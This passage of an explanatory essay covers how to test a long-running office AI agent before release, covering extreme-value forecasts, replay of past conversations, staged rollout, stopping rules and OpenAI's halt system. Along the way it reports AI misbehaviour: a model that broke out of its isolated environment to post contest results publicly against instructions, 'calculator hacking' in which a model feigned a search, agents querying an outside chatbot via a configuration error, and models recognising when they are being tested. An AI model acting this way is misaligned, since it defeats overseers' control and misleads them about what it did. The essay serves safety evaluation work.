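Running each of the 1,000 tasks once would probably have shown no failure. But on this curve, the first 100 copies would send out about seven confidential files in the 25 days they take to do 100,000 tasks. The whole deployment would send out about 2,500.

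Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with queries that tried to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also used small tests that contained no high-risk queries to forecast how common such queries would be. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while a simpler statistical method was off by a factor of thousands.

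Another of their experiments is closer to the office agent. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions, each making a model an assistant in a field such as sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast how many sets would lead the model to choose the bad action, using only samples in which none did. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11.

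With errors this large, the company could forecast seven leaked files and see one or seventy. The forecast is good enough to show that a clean test doesn't make the agent safe to release, but too rough for deciding how much money to set aside for compensation. Going from 1,000 tasks to 36 million also means extrapolating by a factor of 36,000, while Jones and colleagues tried only a factor of 1,000. They assumed that the mix of queries stays the same, and they scored single responses, so their method wouldn't detect a danger that builds up over 90 days.

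Running 1,000 tasks 1,000 times each would cost $500,000 at 50 cents a run. To reduce the cost, Jones and colleagues suggest that testers stop early on tasks that are unlikely to be among the ten riskiest.

### Simulating deployment with past conversations

The extreme-value method needs a sample that resembles real work, and a developer with an earlier product can get one from its records. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-5.4 by having the new model rewrite the last reply in old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) assesses this replay method using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

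Software graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, the same graders examined real conversations so the researchers could see how wrong the forecasts had been, a check that few safety tests include.

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time, against 54 percent for the prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change. That assumption was hard to beat for the nine of 20 rates that changed by a factor of less than 1.5. Developers mainly need forecasts for the behaviours that change more,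 and the simulation was closer than the assumption for 8 of those 11.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of this error arose because the test software differed from the real product. If the two had matched, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

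An office agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot, because a test can't repeat real actions such as paying last month's invoices. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the responses of an agent's tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked this information, the third model chose the simulated session only 11.6 percent of the time.

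Simulated tools can give convincing but wrong responses. If a simulated bank returns a plausible balance instead of the true one, the test won't show whether the agent would have overdrawn the account. Simulations can also be too small to catch rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

### Comparing an old copy with a fresh one

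Google's researchers isolated what users had learned about ads by comparing long-exposed users with newly assigned ones on the same day. The office company can run a similar test on day 60 by giving the same day's work to a copy of the model that has been running since the start and to a fresh copy. Only one copy can act on the office's real accounts, so the other uses simulated tools.

The old copy has learned how the office works, so it should make fewer mistakes than the fresh copy. This advantage can hide the effect of errors it has accumulated, such as outdated instructions in its notes. A third copy, which starts fresh but gets notes about the office that a person has checked, helps to separate the two effects. Suppose the fresh copy gets 8 percent of tasks wrong, the old copy 7 percent and the copy with checked notes 4 percent. The old copy does better than the fresh one, but the third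 copy's result shows that accumulated errors add three percentage points to the old copy's error rate.

To reliably distinguish a rate of 4 percent from a rate of 7 percent, the company needs about 900 tasks for each version, or one day's work from 23 offices. Keeping 23 copies running for 60 days costs about $28,000, and checking all the answers costs another $41,000. The company can look for the cause by giving a fresh copy only the old notes or only the old files.

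This design has worked well for ads, but the evidence for using it on AI agents is mostly indirect. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them on this helped them stay within their instructions for longer. The comparison can't reveal changes that affect all three copies equally. For example, if staff have stopped checking the agent's work by day 60, they won't notice a mistake by any of the copies.

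### Running many copies together

In OpenAI's July incident, the attack gained momentum only after more than three days. A trial of how copies of an agent behave together should therefore last at least a week. It should also include opportunities to misbehave, such as some impossible tasks and a shared folder the copies have no permission to use.

Running 1,000 copies for a week costs $140,000, but it counts as only one trial if the copies can all affect one another. For the same money, the company could run ten separate groups of 100. Even if none of the groups failed, the true failure rate per group could still be as high as 26 percent. The groups would also be too small to show what 1,000 copies can discover by sharing information. Running copies together is useful for finding out how things can go wrong, but it can't show that a failure is rare.

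Some developers could run a trial at full size. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) mentions that OpenAI combined 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, Navier–Stokes.

The office agent will also deal with agents from other firms, for example when it negotiates with a supplier. The company should test it with several of these agents for long enough that both sides can adapt. The pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues tested took time to restore high profits with new partners, so a brief test would have missed the problem. The evidence for this kind of test comes mainly from simulated markets. To run one, a company needs the other firms' cooperation, or at least permission to use their agents in a trial.

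### What short tests are good for

Much shorter tests will find many of the faults, so the company shouldn't begin with a 90-day run. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated trials of customer-service agents, where a batch of 100 runs took less than ten minutes. The trials exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server setup before any customer encountered them. But the simulation used stand-ins for every tool that changes something, so it couldn't test lasting effects.

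Short tests can also predict results on longer ones. For *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (presented at NeurIPS 2025), Brown, Du Toit and colleagues designed simple tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks. Another test, which takes about ten steps, correlated strongly with many tests that take hundreds. The researchers call these results preliminary, and their predictions of SWE-bench scores had large margins of error.

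A high correlation means that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, but scores on the second test can still be much lower. If three models score 60, 70 and 80 on a short test and 20, 30 and 40 on a long one, the correlation is perfect, though each model has lost 40 points. A brief test could therefore help the company choose among models, but it couldn't show whether the best one is good enough for 90 days. SWE-bench measures whether an agent completes a task, so a test that predicts the SWE-bench score may not predict what the agent damages along the way.

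A failure can appear late because an agent keeps trying. OpenAI had a model work on a public contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The contest's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, got out and submitted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, and after a half-hour test, testers might have concluded that this one would too.

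### Staged release and stopping rules

If all 10,000 copies start on the same day, a fault that appears on a copy's 60th day will hit every office at once. The company could instead start 100 copies first, another 1,000 on day 30 and the rest on day 90. The fault would then reach only 100 offices on day 60, and the company would have a month to respond before the fault reached the next 1,000. The drawback is that most customers would wait three months for their copies to start.

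The company should also keep a holdout group of 500 similar offices, chosen at random, that go without the agent. Comparing them with the offices that have it would show slow changes that nobody connects with the agent, such as suppliers raising their prices because the agent never bargains. Offices that do business with one another should be in the same group, since the agent in one may affect the other. If the company charges $30 a day for an agent, this holdout costs it $450,000 in profit. Ninety days may still be too short, because Pandora's ads took more than a year to have their full effect.

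Before the release, the company should write down what would make it stop. For example, it might suspend all payments after one payment to a fraudster, and postpone the next group if the weekly error rate exceeds 10 percent. When a problem appears, managers have reasons to continue. Facebook's management delayed changes that threatened its engagement metric, and in June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff found that the agents in a run were communicating and advised that the run need not stop.

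OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such rule. If monitoring software finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts several teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. If computing made up the whole $20 cost of an agent-day, the same monitoring would add $3.6 million to the cost of the office company's deployment.

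The rules must account for frequent checks. If the company tests each day's error rate separately and stops at any result that would occur by chance 5 percent of the time, it has a 99 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 90 days. Lowering the threshold from 5 to about 0.06 percent keeps the overall chance of a false alarm near 5 percent, but the company will miss smaller changes.

### Trading rules and OpenAI's halt system

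The European Commission has required investment firms to take some of these precautions since January 2018, when its Delegated Regulation 2017/589 took effect. Firms must test trading algorithms separately from their live systems and check that the algorithms don't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. Every year they must also test their systems with twice the highest number of messages and trades from the previous six months. This load test shows whether the systems can handle the volume, but not how other traders' algorithms would react to it.

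The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires a broker's systems to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that appear to be mistakes. It doesn't prescribe how to test an algorithm. In August 2012, a faulty software update caused the broker Knight Capital to send millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The cause was a bug rather than a proxy failure, but the incident shows that warnings don't help unless someone acts on them. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened.

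AI developers' arrangements are newer and largely designed by the developers themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages: research, use by employees and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out. Before giving employees a model, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and whether monitoring software can detect unsafe actions. 日本時事新聞 reports that some of these tests replay past coding sessions.

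| | EU rules for trading algorithms | OpenAI's published practice |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Preset limits on orders and positions | Use by employees before public release |
| Alerts | Within five seconds | Within 30 minutes, as an aim |
| Stopping | Immediate cancellation of all unexecuted orders | No further model output within 35 seconds |
| Enforcement | Financial regulators | The company's own review bodies |

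OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system with the 35-second delay. A research program must request permission each time it needs more output from a model. When staff or monitoring software mark a job as stopped, the system refuses its next request. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room itself fails, the system refuses all requests, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. Control Room covers OpenAI's most advanced research, while the company's public services have separate ways to shut a model down.

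Deciding to stop a run can take much longer than stopping it. On September 20, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI should have stopped the run about two hours earlier under its 30-minute rule. If each of the 10,000 office copies took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds, but about 10 million in the time OpenAI took to stop this run.

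Stopping can also cause damage. A copy that halts after paying an invoice but before recording the payment may pay it again when it restarts. The company should therefore interrupt some copies mid-task during the trial and check what happens afterwards. It also has to fix the problem that prompted a stop before it restarts the copies, or they will resume the same behaviour, as the fund company's selling program did after the trading pause in May 2010.

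In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The decision showed publicly that the company can hold back a model, which is better evidence than a promise, but outsiders still can't judge the models that passed. OpenAI's chief executive had offered outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use, as a goal the company is still working towards.

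### New models, recognizable tests and permanent damage

Williams and colleagues studied four models released between August 2025 and March 2026, on average less than three months apart. A 90-day test of each model would often have ended after its successor was out. According to OpenAI's *updating our preparedness framework*, the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its automated tests have to keep pace.

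The office company can avoid some of the work by keeping the notes and files of copies that have reached day 60, giving them to the new model and running it from there for a week. This tests the upgrade that customers would experience, but it can't show what the new model would have written in its own notes during the first 60 days.

Models can also tell many tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked which came from tests. It correctly classified at least 98.9 percent of the sessions from traditional tests and mistook only about 5 percent of real conversations for tests. But a model that can identify tests when asked may not think about whether it is being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that its alignment was being tested in 1 to 27 percent of the sessions from alignment tests, and in only about 0.02 percent of real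 conversations. In simulated deployments, all of these rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, which strongly supports building tests from real work. A long test still gives a model more opportunities to notice something artificial. If it has a 1 percent chance of noticing each day, it has about a 60 percent chance of noticing at least once in 90 days.

A staged release doesn't help with the first case of an irreversible harm. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had submitted to the public contest, but other participants had already seen the method and used it. That leak did little harm. If the office agent emails a client's medical records to a stranger, improving the next version won't make them private again.

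The company can make some actions reversible, for example by holding payments for a day and keeping copies of deleted files. It can require a person's approval before any action that remains irreversible. If 1 percent of the 36 million tasks needed approval and each approval took a minute, the reviews would take 6,000 hours and cost $360,000. The reviewers would also have to keep reading carefully after weeks in which nearly every request had been fine.
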